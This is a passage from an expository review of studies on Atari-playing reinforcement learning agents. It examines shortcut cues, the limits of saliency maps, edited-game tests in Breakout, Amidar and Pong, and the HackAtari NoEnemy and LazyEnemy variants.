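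The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Gamrian and Goldberg changed the frames the agent received without changing the agent. They collected frames from the original and altered games and trained a pair of networks to translate between the two styles. The two sets had no matching frames, so the training relied on a consistency requirement that a frame translated into the other style and back should match the starting frame. During play, one of the networks redrew each altered frame in the original style, and the agent chose its action from the redrawn version.

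The translations were imperfect, with missing balls and smudged bricks in some frames, and Gamrian and Goldberg used the game score to choose the best version of the translator. Even so, the agent recovered to 300 points or more every time. The unfamiliar images had caused the failure, since the agent could still play Breakout and the altered games required no new skill.

The translator does not reveal which cue the agent used, because it restores the whole original picture, including whatever the agent relied on. In the invented game with the falling object, it would put the shadow back in its original place, so an agent that relied on the shadow and a fragile agent would both recover.

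Gamrian and Goldberg repeated the exercise with Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game. An agent trained on the first level scored 0 on each of the other three, and translation raised its scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. The player is supposed to collect colourful cars worth 1,000 points each, but the translator often coloured them red like the ordinary cars. The agent then avoided them, which is more informative about its behaviour than a low score.

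### Training further on the altered game

An agent that has learned something general about Breakout should adapt to a variant faster than an untrained network. Kansky and colleagues tested this with progressive networks, which freeze the network trained on the first game and connect it to a new network that learns the second. After 100,000 frames on the ordinary board, a progressive network still needed substantial training to handle the middle wall, while the schema network needed no additional training.

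Gamrian and Goldberg found that learning the altered boards from their trained agent was no faster than training from scratch, and sometimes worse. They tried retraining all of the agent's layers, freezing some and resetting others to random values. On the board with the brick-sized rectangle, networks trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while those that started from the trained agent had difficulty passing 200.

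Farebrother and colleagues suspected that DQN was overfitting. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, DQN's scores on two other modes rose early in its training on the default mode, then fell as that training continued. The pattern was not clear in Breakout. They then retrained DQN with two standard remedies. One, ℓ₂ regularization, penalises large weights θ by adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the quantity that training minimises. The other, dropout, switches off a random share of the network's units at each pass so that the network can't rely on a few of them.

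The table shows what happened in Breakout with hidden bricks.

| Starting point | No further training | After 10 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 17.7 | 67.6 |
| DQN trained on the default mode | 43.4 | 11.5 | 69.1 |
| The same, with regularization | 31.0 | 48.2 | 96.1 |

Regularization lowered the agent's score when it first played the variant but made it adapt much faster. Which of the two trained agents scores higher therefore depends on whether they are tested immediately or after adapting. Farebrother and colleagues chose the strength of both remedies by testing them on Freeway, where regularization improved the immediate scores, so other settings might have suited Breakout better.

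The ordinary agent's row agrees with Gamrian and Goldberg's result, because previous training gave it almost no advantage by the end. The regularized agent did benefit, which suggests that the failure to transfer is partly due to how people usually train these networks. An immediate test could not have shown this, because a network may contain useful features that its current policy doesn't use well.

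### Red bricks and a red ball

Blüml and colleagues returned to Breakout in 2025 with newer agents, which they trained for much longer (200 million frames). Their software, HackAtari, can recolour objects separately by overwriting values in the console's memory. In one variant all the bricks are red, and in another the paddle and ball are red. They tested DQN, PPO, IMPALA and three relatives of DQN. C51 predicts a distribution of possible returns, M-DQN steadies training by adding a term to the reward, and i-DQN learns several successive value updates at once.

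| Agent | Original | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| M-DQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |

Red bricks made little difference to most agents. The clear exception is i-DQN, which lost more than half its score. C51 may also have lost some, but its confidence intervals overlap. The red paddle and ball ruined the scores of all the agents except IMPALA, which kept about a quarter of its score. A randomly acting agent scores about 1 on all three versions.

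Human players averaged 8.35 on the original and 10.31 with the red paddle and ball. The intervals around both figures are wide, so the recolouring may not have helped people, but there is no sign that it hurt them. (IMPALA's reduced score was still far above theirs.)

People, however, saw the game in colour. Blüml and colleagues gave their PPO agent the usual small greyscale frames. A common formula for the grey level is

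Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

By this formula, a pure red is about 30% as bright as white, and a darker red is dimmer. Shrinking the frame can dim a small ball further by blending it with the black around it. Whether the ball stayed visible depends on the exact shade, but HackAtari's list of available changes, *Modifications*, gives the colours only by name. The human control shows that the variant is easy for someone who can see the ball, but it can't show whether the agents could see it.

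Some of the scores suggest that the ball did not vanish completely. M-DQN's 15 is well above random play, and its weights came from the same public collection as DQN's, so the two probably received similar frames. IMPALA's 76 is stronger evidence if its frames went through the same conversion. But the ball could still have been much fainter than anything in the networks' training frames.

Two experiments would help to settle whether poor visibility causes the loss of score. HackAtari can also turn the paddle and ball black, white, blue or green, so researchers could test the agent with each colour. If its scores rose and fell with the greyscale contrast between the ball and the background, poor visibility would be the likely cause. Researchers could also train a new agent with the red ball from the start, to check that the frames contain enough information to play the game.

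It is unclear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method may be the reason, including how it collects data and smooths its updates. Its larger network could also have helped. According to the main text of their paper, PPO used the same simple network as DQN, but according to the appendix, it used one in the style of IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the network alone cannot explain the difference, because PPO's score fell to 4.

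### What the paddle was following

All these results show that the agents' competence was narrow. An agent could score hundreds of points on the board it was trained on and close to nothing after a change that did not alter the rules. Calling this a shortcut also requires evidence that the agent relied on a cue other than the ball and the paddle.

The 2025 results, if anything, point the other way. Red bricks alter a much larger area of the screen than a red paddle and ball do, and i-DQN's loss shows that the change reached at least one agent's input. Yet DQN, PPO and M-DQN played as before with red bricks, but couldn't cope with a change to the paddle and ball, the two objects a competent player is supposed to watch. This is hard to explain if the agents were ignoring both objects. It is easier to explain if they used the intended cues but recognised them only at their usual brightness.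 One might still call brightness a shortcut for identifying the ball, but that is a narrower claim than saying that the agents play without tracking it. Because the paddle and ball changed colour together, the scores can't show which of the two the agents failed to recognise.

The added rectangle is harder to explain this way, because the ball and paddle looked the same. The A3C agent may have learned to treat any bright patch in the open space below the bricks as the ball. That rule works in ordinary Breakout, since nothing else appears there. Gamrian and Goldberg's moving square could have tested this. If the agent took the square for the ball, the paddle should have moved each time the square jumped. They report a score of 0 for that version, but not where the paddle went.

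## Interventions that test what saliency maps suggest

In the Breakout studies, researchers altered the game first and looked for an explanation afterwards. Other researchers started with an explanation, often one suggested by a saliency map, and predicted what would happen in an altered game if it were true. Most of their tests used Breakout or Amidar, a maze game.

### What a saliency map measures

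Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, give a formula for the blurring method. If I is a frame and I′ is the same frame with a blur around the point (i, j), the saliency of that point is

S(i, j) = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u(I) is the list of raw scores that the network assigns to the possible actions before it converts them into probabilities.

A large change in the raw scores does not always change what the agent does. Suppose three actions have raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, and a blur raises each by 2. The saliency is 6, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. Now suppose two actions have scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and a blur swaps them. The saliency is only 0.01, but the agent's preferred action has changed.

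People usually take these maps to show more than sensitivity to blurring. In Breakout, a player can clear a column of bricks so that the ball passes through and bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking many bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues saw one part of the wall light up in the map of their agent's critic and stay bright for about 70 frames. They concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

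Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how often researchers tested the conclusions they drew from saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They ran further experiments for only three of the claims. The sample was small and uneven, with 17 of the claims coming from *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) alone.

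Some of the claims were too vague to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation would disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results.

*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018) reports two of the three experiments. Its visualisations suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet right beside a path the agent had taken in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and kept to its trained moves. In Space Invaders, where their agent tended to shoot from the far left, they turned the triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent still tried to shoot from the far left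 and failed to clear the ships. These examples were hand-picked, but they test predictions about the agent's behaviour.

### Toybox and the editing of game state

An emulated Atari game is hard to edit because its state is a block of unlabelled memory. Foley, Tosch and colleagues therefore rewrote Atari games from scratch in *ToyBox* (2018). A researcher can pause a Toybox game at any moment, export its state as readable text, change it and let the agent continue playing. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders.

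Toybox's copies of the games are close but not exact. To check them, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms and compared their scores in Toybox and the emulator. The agents performed similarly in both and ranked in roughly the same order, except in Space Invaders, where the scores are not comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

Unlike painting on the screen, editing the game's state keeps the picture consistent with the rules, so the researcher can watch what the agent does over the following minutes. If the researcher deletes a brick from the state, the game draws the gap and the ball flies through it. The ball would still bounce off a brick that had only been painted over.

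Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as a blur, alters pixels but not the game, and may produce an image for which the network's output is meaningless. A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the concept under study, such as mirroring the Breakout wall along with its tunnel. A "fat-hand" change also alters something else that matters. For example, moving the player changes its distance from every enemy.

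Editing a game's state can still change more than the intended variable (a "fat-hand" intervention), and it may produce an image the agent has never seen. Whoever edits the state also has to know the game's rules. For example, Tosch and colleagues found that Amidar's enemies appear to move in fixed loops, which Toybox reproduces with a lookup table, so an enemy moved by hand jumps to its next scheduled position.

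### Tunnels in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues put the tunnel claim into their three-part form: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly built tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. They trained an agent with A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, and took a frame whose saliency map was bright around a tunnel. They shifted the bricks sideways, in one version also moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and measured the saliency around the tunnel. In other versions, they mirrored the bricks or the whole scene.

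If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the bright area of the saliency map should move with the tunnel. But shifting the bricks left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them right made it more salient. Mirroring the scene did not mirror the map either. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis did not hold for all possible tunnels and that the brightness depended heavily on location.

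This experiment measured the map in new positions, but not where the agent aimed. Foley and colleagues had already tested aim with two PPO agents, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. For each brick on the board, they removed all the others in its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel. The agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes to break that brick, and they repeated each test 30 times.

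The median time to break the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick's position. The first agent tended to send the ball to the right side and the second to the central column, whatever the board looked like. Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels wherever they find them. An agent that keeps hitting the ball to the same place will dig a tunnel there whether or not it represents tunnels. However, the test doesn't exclude a narrower skill of aiming at gaps in that one column.

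The same agents coped well when the researchers changed the ball's starting angle. The 50-million-step agent cleared the board at least once from every angle that allowed play (a ball launched horizontally never reaches a brick or the paddle). This is hard to do with a memorised sequence of moves, which suggests that the agent was following the ball, the intended cue, even though it wasn't aiming at tunnels in general.

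### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it covers each one. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one is fatal. The game is deterministic, so an agent can do well by repeating a safe route. To keep its place on the route, it could use anything that shows how far the game has progressed, such as the enemies' positions, the covered segments or the score at the edge of the screen.

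Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. They hypothesised that the agent used the score as a guide to crossing the board and therefore followed similar paths from game to game. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at a number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
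- starting it at 3,000 and reducing it by 1 to 20 at every step

They recorded the agent's reward and the average saliency of the score over the first 1,000 steps, and averaged the results over 50 samples. All four changes affected the total reward, typically because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly lowered it. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern throughout.

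Atrey and colleagues then compared how much the reward and the saliency changed from the original run. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. They call all but one of these correlations insignificant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are weak either way. The map showed that the score influenced the network, but not which changes to the score would lower the agent's reward.

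Whether the hypothesis itself failed is less clear. Changing only the displayed score affected how long the agent survived, so its behaviour depended on the score. The digits were familiar, so the agent was probably not just reacting to strange shapes. But this doesn't establish that the agent used the score to find its place on a route. One wrong move can ruin a memorised route, so any disturbance might have been fatal, and the experiment had no control that changed an equally large but irrelevant patch of the screen.

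A more specific test would show the agent an old score. If the display at step 500 showed the score from step 200, an agent that used the score to look up its next move should start repeating its moves from step 200. Mere confusion about the wrong score would not explain that repetition.

### Enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues watched the saliency maps and noticed that enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached the player. They hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies so it could avoid them. They first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the enemies' saliency again.

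The researchers report no correlation in either case and conclude that human observers had imagined the pattern. With blurring, however, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and four of the five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. With object masking, moving the enemies gave correlations within 0.07 of zero. The weak pattern in ordinary play therefore probably came from something else that varied along the agent's route.

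The hypothesis failed at its first step because moving an enemy closer did not reliably make it more salient. An agent could still avoid enemies without this link between distance and salience, so the claim about behaviour needs a separate test. Tosch and colleagues tested this claim by changing how the enemies moved. In one version the enemies turned at random at each junction, and in another they chased the player on sight. The researchers also started all the enemies near the player.

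The agent did surprisingly well when surrounded by enemies, but the researchers found that it was using the jump button, which lets the player pass enemies, at the start of the game. With jumping disabled, it did about as well as before against enemies on their usual loops but died quickly against enemies that moved differently. Tosch and colleagues infer that agents may have memorised enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them. The result fits that explanation, but enemies that chase the player are also harder to escape, and the researchers had no agent trained against them for comparison.

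### Small edits to the Amidar board

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, though they did not start from a saliency map. They built an editable copy of Amidar and trained an improved version of DQN on it. Their results show how easily an edit can disrupt an agent, whatever cue it uses.

They divide game states into three groups. The agent reaches on-policy states by following its policy from the usual start. It doesn't normally visit off-policy states, but some other sequence of moves would reach them. Unreachable states are valid under the rules, but no sequence of moves from the usual start leads to them. An example is a starting state with a segment already covered, because the game never begins that way.

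Witty and colleagues tested the agent in off-policy states by having it take over games that people or other agents had begun, or by making it play 10 or 20 random moves partway through its own game. They tested it in unreachable states by editing the board before play. They also trained a separate agent on each kind of edited board to see how much reward was available there.

| Edit before the game starts | Reward of an agent trained on that edit, as a share of the original agent's normal reward |
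|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Shift one enemy 1–20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Cover one to four segments in advance | 77% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |

The original agent did worst when segments were already covered or the player started elsewhere. It mostly stood still and often died without covering any segments. In one example, covering one segment in advance cut its reward to roughly a tenth, even though the agent had slightly less of the board left to complete. The last two rows of the table show that these boards were not much harder for an agent that had trained on them. The 14% with fewer enemies is odd, because that change should make the game easier. Training probably went wrong in that case, so the comparison can't explain the original agent's result there.

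Witty and colleagues also measured v̂(s) − v(s), the reward the agent's network predicted from a state minus the reward the agent then collected. In ordinary play, the errors were small and about equally often positive and negative. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated the reward. The agent therefore had difficulty even on some boards that the normal game can produce, although it performed worse on unreachable ones.

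These results suggest that the agent was fragile more than that it relied on a particular wrong cue. The boards that caused the worst failures produced last-layer activations far from those for training states, as one would expect if the network did not recognise the boards. More varied training helped. An agent that began each training game with 50 random moves scored almost twice as much as the original agent on the edited boards and in games that people had started. But training the agent for longer on the normal game slightly reduced performance elsewhere.

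If covering one segment can leave an agent standing still, an agent's early death after a change to the Amidar score is weak evidence of how it used the score. But the two studies trained different kinds of agent, and the A2C agent in the score experiment may have been less fragile.

### What the maps can support

One defense of saliency maps is that a map might correctly show where a network is sensitive even if the researcher is wrong about why. Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps showed this sensitivity by planting a cue, much as de Haan and colleagues did with the previous action. Greydanus's team drew pixels at the top of each frame to encode an expert player's most probable action, then trained networks to predict that action. For control networks, the pixels were random.

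The researchers could not tell the two groups of agents apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried. Among 31 students shown a pair of Breakout agents, the share who correctly judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. This is good evidence that saliency maps can reveal a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is a conspicuous patch that contains the answer.

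In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested a cue that was already part of the games, the on-screen score. They trained networks to predict from the screen whether the player had just scored. Saliency maps highlighted the score display in Seaquest and the ball in Breakout. When they removed the display from both games, the Seaquest predictions became much noisier and the Breakout predictions did not change, as the maps had suggested. The results differed because Seaquest updates the displayed score immediately, while Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help with the prediction.

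The maps were less useful for predicting play. Michaud and colleagues trained new agents in Seaquest without the score display, using either the true reward or the noisy predictions. The agent trained on the predictions still scored 540, compared with 934 for the agent trained on the true reward. The networks they studied predict rewards and do not choose actions, so this is only indirect evidence about saliency maps of a policy. But as with raw action scores, a large change in a network's output may make little difference to behaviour.

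The cases from Atrey and colleagues mostly fit this defence. The network was sensitive to the tunnel in the original frame, even though the agents Foley and colleagues tested did not aim at tunnels in general. Changing the Amidar score affected behaviour, as a bright score display in the saliency map would suggest. The researchers' visual impression of the saliency on enemies was wrong, and measuring the saliency corrected it.

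The defence also limits what a saliency map can establish, because an agent that is sensitive to a blur may not be sensitive to a change that can occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to explore an agent's behaviour but not to explain it. The claims about the tunnel and about nearby enemies both needed tests of the agent's behaviour as well as maps.

Researchers still rely on saliency maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists them among the main approaches and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their earlier use as mainly exploratory and proposes a more systematic way to use them to study agents' attention.

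Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that researchers still cannot verify most saliency maps because nobody knows the network's true reasons. They point out that Greydanus and colleagues could confirm their maps only where they had planted the cue. Maier and colleagues built a copy of the Atari console that matches a reference emulator exactly on 64 games and supplies approximate gradients, which many saliency methods need. Researchers can therefore use a method to identify which parts of the console's memory or program produced a given pixel, and compare the result with the known mechanism. So far, the team has demonstrated this on the path from the joystick to the screen, without a trained agent. A method that fails on the console would be suspect for agents too, but success there would not show that it works on a neural network.

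## Pong: a decision tree's shortcut put to the test

A decision tree contains the rule an agent follows, which a saliency map does not. Delfosse and colleagues read one such tree and found that it compared the two paddles, whereas a competent player would look at the ball. They then altered the game to test whether the tree and ordinary pixel-based agents could play without the paddle cue.

In the Atari version of Pong, the agent moves the right paddle up and down and the console controls the left one. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so a 21–2 win counts as 19 and a 21–6 loss as −15.

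### From a list of objects to a move

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage that passes on only quantities a person can name, so that nothing else can influence the later stages. A SCoBot comes about in four steps:

1. OCAtari, the software that reads objects from the console's memory, lists what is on the screen. Each entry has a class (ball, player, opponent), a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation.
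2. Fixed functions turn the list into relations, such as an object's velocity or the signed vertical distance D(a, b) between two objects.
3. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units chooses an action from these numbers. PPO trains it on 20 million frames of the game.
4. VIPER distils the trained network into a decision tree, which then plays in its place.

The relations matter because a tree tests one number at a time against a threshold. Checking whether the ball is above the paddle means comparing two positions, and a tree given only positions would need many tests to approximate that comparison. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while networks given the same objects did markedly worse in only one, because a network can compute the distances from the positions.

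As a side effect, the shortcut becomes as easy to express as the intended rule. A good player needs D(player, ball), but the same list also includes D(player, opponent), and a tree can use either with a single question.

The resulting agent played Pong well, with an average score of 17.2, compared with 16.4 for a convolutional network trained with PPO on screen images for the same number of frames. Random play scores −20.7.

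### The branch that compares the paddles

Delfosse and colleagues explain a decision by tracing one game state through the tree's conditions to the resulting action. In their Pong example, the agent chose its move based on the vertical distance between its paddle and the opponent's. They conclude that the agent was "largely ignoring the ball's position".

The word "largely" is needed because one path through a tree covers only one kind of situation, and other branches may well test the ball's position or velocity. Counting how many of the agent's decisions over a whole match passed through such a test would show how typical this branch is, but Delfosse and colleagues don't give that count. Based on this branch alone, the shortcut hypothesis is that the agent positions its paddle mainly according to the height of the opponent's paddle.

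### Why the opponent's paddle is a good guide

The console moves the opponent's paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. To measure how closely, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. They report three correlation coefficients:

- Pearson's coefficient, which measures how well a straight line relates the two heights, was 99.6%.
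- Spearman's, which does the same for their ranks, was 99.5%.
- Kendall's was 96.4%. It compares every pair of recorded moments and subtracts the share in which the two heights changed in opposite directions from the share in which they changed in the same direction. Ignoring ties, 96.4% means that they agreed in about 98% of pairs.

The Pearson coefficient of 0.996 leaves 1 − 0.996² ≈ 0.8% of the variance in the ball's height unexplained. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the 156 pixels that the player's paddle can cover, its height has a standard deviation of 156/√12 ≈ 45 pixels. Guessing the ball's height from the opponent's paddle would then give a typical error of roughly √0.008 × 45 ≈ 4 pixels. The player's paddle is 16 pixels high, so it can be off by about 8 pixels in either direction and still return the ball.

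An agent mostly needs to return the ball. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a ball hit with the middle of the paddle comes off flat and is easy for the opponent to reach, while one hit with the outer three pixels at either end comes off steeply and often wins the point. An agent that keeps returning the ball will sometimes hit it with one of the ends, even if its aim is poor.

The correlation is limited because it comes from random play and combines all phases of the game. A trained agent wins points when the opponent's paddle fails to keep up with a steep shot, so the heights of the ball and that paddle probably match less closely in its matches. This may not weaken the shortcut much, since the ball is moving away from the agent at those moments. A separate correlation for frames in which the ball is approaching the agent would be more informative.

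Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more dependable cue. This is plausible for agents that see pixels. It is less convincing for the SCoBot, which gets the ball's position from the console's memory, unless the software also drops the ball from its list whenever it isn't visible.

They describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised it as a possibility. The paper reports training a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units on a custom version of Pong, against two hand-written opponents. One tracked the ball at all times, as the Atari opponent does. The other tracked the ball only while it was approaching, and otherwise moved up or down at random. Agents trained against the constant tracker did better, often reaching 21 points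 after about 6,000 training iterations. The paper suggests that these agents used the opponent's paddle "as an additional indicator of ball position" and would generalise poorly, and it describes them as unsuitable for matches against people.

The word "additional" describes a weaker shortcut than the one in the tree. An agent that uses both the ball and the paddle resembles the averager in the invented game with the falling object and its shadow.

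### Hiding the opponent and holding it still

Delfosse and colleagues tested the hypothesis with two variants of Pong, both made with the HackAtari software.

**NoEnemy** hides the opponent's paddle. The opponent still plays as usual and still returns the ball, so only what the agent observes has changed.

**LazyEnemy** leaves the paddle visible but stops it from moving while the ball travels toward the agent. *HackAtari* (2024) says the opponent stands still after returning a shot until the player hits the ball. Blüml and colleagues explain that the software checks the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the value is positive (the ball is moving right), overwrites the opponent's height with the previous one. The paddle therefore stays where it last hit the ball, and its height no longer shows where the ball is going.

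On NoEnemy, both the SCoBot and the convolutional PPO agent fell to about the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues use a scale on which a random player's score (−20.7) is 0% and a human's (14.6) is 100%, and both agents dropped from a little over 100% to around 0%. Several DQN agents dropped similarly, including one that had completely outplayed its opponent in the ordinary game but could no longer return the ball.

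The fullest LazyEnemy results come from Blüml and colleagues, who tested six algorithms in 2025. Their agents had trained on ordinary Pong for 200 million frames, ten times as many as the 2024 agents. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows the agent's lead over a random player on LazyEnemy as a share of its lead on the original game. Random play scores −20.6 on both versions.

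| Agent | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Lead over random play kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) | 14% |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) | 30% |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) | 15% |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) | 90% |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) | 7% |
| M-DQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) | 11% |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, though they still scored a few points in each match, which a random player almost never does. Even with ten times the training, they had evidently not learned to play without relying on the opponent's usual behavior.

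LazyEnemy shouldn't be harder than the original game, because an opponent that stands still while the ball is away from it starts late for the next shot. People who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes scored −15.2 on the original and −12.2 on LazyEnemy, but the confidence intervals were wide (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). They lost badly on both versions, so their scores can't show whether the variant is harder for someone who plays well. Most of the agents' scores collapsed to about the level of these human beginners.

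Two other PPO agents provide better evidence that LazyEnemy is playable. Blüml and colleagues trained them on masks that show the detected objects without the background. After only 40 million frames of training, one scored 18 on the original game and 12 on LazyEnemy, and the other scored 19 and 12. If their masks included the opponent's paddle, as they would if they showed all of Pong's moving objects, an agent can see that paddle throughout training without learning to depend on it as heavily as the ordinary PPO agent apparently did.

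### An agent that never saw the opponent

A player might need to see the opponent to win at Pong, for example to aim away from it. Hiding the opponent's paddle would then make the game harder for everyone. Ruling this out requires an agent that learned without that paddle, and Delfosse and colleagues trained one by deleting the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects.

This agent averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent, a difference well within the spread between runs (about 1.8 for each). It also played NoEnemy successfully. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it won by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach, which doesn't require knowing where the opponent is.

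The result shows that information about the ball and the player's own paddle is enough, as Bastani and colleagues' perfect-scoring tree had suggested. It also helps explain how the shortcut could persist through training, since playing without it earned practically no extra reward.

This agent's list of objects never contained the opponent, and the opponent plays the same way whether or not the screen shows it. The agent therefore receives the same inputs in NoEnemy as in ordinary Pong, so being able to play ordinary Pong is enough to play NoEnemy. For this reason, the control doesn't show that the agent copes well with unfamiliar situations.

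It is also an imperfect control, because Delfosse and colleagues removed several other inputs they considered unimportant at the same time, including colours, speeds and straight-line distances. These removals don't affect whether the variant is playable, but they make it harder to attribute a difference between the two agents to the opponent's paddle alone.

They also mention a comparison that kept the inputs the same but changed the reward. Because an untrained agent rarely scores (a random player waits about 2,200 steps for a point), they added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height. A beginner then hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. They report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, but give no scores on the variants. If this holds up, the shortcut depends on what the reward encourages early in training as well as on which cues are available.

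### What the saliency maps had marked

In the unmodified game, saliency maps for the pixel-based PPO and DQN agents highlighted the three moving objects: the ball, the player's paddle and the opponent's paddle. An observer could easily conclude from these maps that the agents were following the ball and trying to send it past the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues say the results on the variants cast doubt on the faithfulness and granularity of such maps. The maps were indeed too coarse to show whether the agent copied the opponent's paddle or avoided it. But they weren't unfaithful if the agent did depend on that paddle.

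Taken at face value, the maps count against the strongest version of the hypothesis for these networks, because they also highlighted the ball, so the networks were probably sensitive to it. Blüml and colleagues write that such an agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, but the maps are at least as consistent with an agent that combines information from the paddle and the ball.

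### Does the tree explain the pixel networks?

The evidence that the SCoBot relied on a shortcut is strong. A decision tree responds only to the numbers it tests, so hiding the opponent can change the SCoBot's play only through branches that use information about the opponent. Its score fell to the level of random play, so those branches must have governed most of its play. The SCoBot received no images, so an unfamiliar image can't have caused the drop.

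When an object is removed from the list, a substitute value must still fill its position. Blüml and colleagues include a variant that removes the opponent this way, and the effect on a tree depends on that value. If the software filled in zeros, for instance, a branch that compares the paddles would behave as if the opponent were at the top edge of the screen. A tree that tracked the ball and used the opponent only for aiming might also go wrong if the substitute value sent it down a branch it would not normally take. However, the branch that Delfosse and colleagues published uses the opponent to decide where to put the paddle.

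The convolutional networks failed the same test, but perhaps for a different reason. Their inputs are different and don't include the distance between the paddles as a precomputed number. There is some reason to expect that they learn the shortcut anyway, since a paddle is larger than the ball and doesn't flicker, but this remains a hypothesis.

NoEnemy is a poor test of that hypothesis because the opponent's paddle was present throughout the networks' training, so a frame without it is unlike those they were trained on. A Pong network could fail because of the unfamiliar frame alone, as the A3C agent did in Breakout when a rectangle appeared on the screen. To separate the two explanations, Delfosse and colleagues would have needed a matched but irrelevant change, such as recolouring the opponent's paddle or moving it a few pixels sideways while it still followed the ball, and they didn't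 test one. They also don't report training a pixel network from the start without the opponent, which would match their control for the SCoBot.

LazyEnemy is a better test than NoEnemy because every object keeps its usual appearance and the opponent moves normally for half of each rally. It breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball only when the agent has to decide where to move. Five algorithms performed much worse on LazyEnemy, which supports the shortcut hypothesis for those agents more strongly than the NoEnemy results do.

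They still don't settle the matter. The opponent's paddle is almost always near the ball's height in ordinary play, so a frame with the ball near the agent and the opponent's paddle far above or below the ball is unusual. An unusual arrangement of familiar objects may be enough to disrupt a network, as it was for Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent. Any variant that separates two closely correlated cues will produce such arrangements, so a more careful choice of variant can't remove this difficulty, but recording where the agent's paddle goes can.

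### The exception

IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6 on LazyEnemy, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. An agent that positioned its paddle based on the position of the opponent's would have lost most of its points there, so IMPALA very probably does not position its paddle this way.

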